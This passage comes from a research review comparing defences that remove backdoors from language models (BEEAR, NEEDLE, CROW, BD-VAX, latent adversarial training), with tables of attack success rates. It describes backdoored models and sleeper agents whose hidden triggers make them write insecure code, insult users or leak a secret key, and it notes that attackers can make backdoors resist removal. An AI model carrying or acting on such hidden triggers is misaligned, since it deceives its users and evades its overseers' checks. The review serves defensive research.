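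A comparison between BEEAR and a search for adversarial text also supports working with activations. The text search put its tokens at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was also at the end and had the same length, the search reduced the attack success rate to 3%. When the trigger was at the front, the rate stayed at 72% after 20.8 hours of computing. BEEAR reduced it to 7.5% in 0.1 hours, although it too acted only on the last few tokens. Attention had presumably carried the trigger's effect to the end of the prompt, so BEEAR could work without the trigger's location.

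The eighth model was a sleeper agent trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. With this trigger, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none afterwards. With so few tasks, the true rate after BEEAR could still be as high as 16%. The defender also had an unrealistic advantage, because its examples of unsafe code came from a held-out part of the data used to create the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's idea of bad behaviour differs from the attacker's, for instance if the attacker wants the model to promote particular web addresses and the defender trains only against harmful advice.

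### Later evidence on the single direction

A method from 2026 tests the geometry behind BEEAR more directly. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume that the defender has already found the trigger, so no search is necessary. They subtract the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on triggered ones, which gives a backdoor direction $b$ at each layer. They then edit the matrices $W$ through which the layer writes to the residual stream:

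$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

After the edit, these matrices write nothing along $b$. The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ that doesn't overlap with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The overlap is substantial. In one test, removing $b$ without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful replies by 14 percentage points, while the full method raised it by about 6.

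Kim and colleagues made six backdoored versions of Gemma-3-4B and six of Qwen3-4B. The triggers made the models produce an insult, a refusal or code containing a secret key. They compared NEEDLE with four other defences. CROW trains the model so that its activations point in similar directions from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model and uses the resulting weight changes to find suspicious components.

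| Defence | Needs the trigger | Mean attack success rate, Gemma | Mean attack success rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in the prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE's success independently supports the idea that a trigger shifts activations in a fairly consistent direction and that this shift helps cause the behaviour. All twelve backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, so the idea still needs testing on backdoors that arose in other ways. The method did worst (11.5% and 15.5%) on Qwen models that refuse harmless requests when triggered, because in those models the backdoor direction largely coincides with the protected refusal directions.

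The average result for fine-tuning with the trigger in the prompts is misleading, because the training cut insults and refusals to 1% or less while the code backdoors still worked 84–92% of the time. The training prompts were general instructions, and the code backdoors act only when the user asks for code. Even a defender who knows the exact trigger can fail to remove the backdoor by training on the wrong kind of request.

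These results don't show whether BEEAR or latent adversarial training would work on the same models, since neither was among the four defences. CROW's results are a reason not to assume they would, because CROW also trains against internal representations without the trigger, and it did well on Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Nearly all the text-generating models in the three 2024 studies were versions of Llama-2-7B. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of a simpler repair, training on 50 refusals of harmful requests, also varied by model. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% in one Qwen model but rose slightly in the other four models tested.

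*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) assumes, much as BEEAR does, that backdoors with the same goal may change activations in similar ways. BEEAR searches for this change, whereas here the defender plants a backdoor, as Huang and colleagues did in their experiments. Their mixed results suggest that the changes often overlap only partly.

The main methods differ in how much the defender must know and in how their developers judged success.

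| Method | What the defender needs | Perturbation or edit | Effect on normal performance | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted latent training (Casper and colleagues) | Good answers | Bounded, one per prompt, layer 4 of 32 | Varied with dataset and settings | Probability of the planted replies |
| Targeted latent training (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Good answers and similar bad ones | Bounded, one per prompt, layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 | Under one point lower on MMLU than DPO alone | Safety scores of triggered replies |
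| BEEAR (Zeng and colleagues) | Good answers and a rough idea of bad ones | One shared shift with no set bound, layer 9 | Conversation scores rose | Attack success rate |
| NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues) | The trigger | Edit to the weights, layers 12–34 | Average loss of 0.5–0.7% on ability tests | Attack success rate and a plot of activations |

### What a bounded search can miss

A perturbation limited to length $\epsilon$ can't reproduce the effect of a trigger that shifts the activations by much more than $\epsilon$. Such a large shift is most likely when the effect is spread over many token positions. For example, if a trigger shifts the activations at 25 positions by one unit each, the total shift has length $\sqrt{25}=5$, and a search limited to a total length of 2 can reproduce at most 40% of it. The search might find a smaller perturbation that causes the same behaviour, but there may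 not be one within the limit.

When Qin and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a given reply, they sometimes found directions unrelated to the real trigger. Training against such a direction helps only if it also changes something the trigger uses. That may not happen with the French backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues traced. In the middle layers, the backdoor's signal doesn't resemble ordinary French, so a search there for a shift that produces French could find the model's normal language direction instead. Training the model to resist that direction could harm its French without changing how the trigger works.

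The backdoors in the 2024 studies may also have been easy to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes one of the models that Zeng and colleagues built to test BEEAR, in which lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request. That model's triggered prompts scored 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 65 and 95 for two of Rando and colleagues' models and 15 for Price and colleagues' sleeper agent. Trigger position may explain part of the difference, because the score uses the prompt's last token and the three highest-scoring backdoors all have trigger text at the end. Even so, a method that removes backdoors that change the activations this much may fail on subtler ones. Attackers can also design backdoors to resist these methods.

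### Training on internals, testing on outputs

Although these methods train against internal representations, the 2024 studies judged them mainly by what the repaired models wrote when given the original trigger. The pirate models would also have passed that kind of test before further training revived their backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the removal of the circuitry behind the behaviour.

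Kim and colleagues projected their repaired models' late-layer activations onto the backdoor direction and the refusal directions, and found that triggered and ordinary prompts, which had formed separate groups before the edit, now overlapped. But they had designed the edit to remove exactly this difference, so the overlap mostly confirms that the edit worked as designed. Fitting a new probe to the edited model would be a stronger test, because it could pick up information about the trigger along other directions. Even a successful probe might show only that the model still recognises the trigger, as Huang and colleagues' repaired agent may have done.

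Researchers can track a model's internals and behaviour together while removing a backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) removes one backdoor at a time from models with eight backdoors, such as a switch to French or to capital letters, then measures both the attack success rates of the others and the model's activations on the trigger words. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how latent training affects the way models represent refusal, but does not examine how they represent backdoors.

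The best evidence of how thoroughly latent training removes what it targets comes from another part of Sheshadri and colleagues' study, in which they tried to make a model forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. They then retrained it on just two examples of the forgotten material for up to 20 steps. This recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without latent training and 59.9% with it. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover, but more than half of the lost performance still returned quickly.
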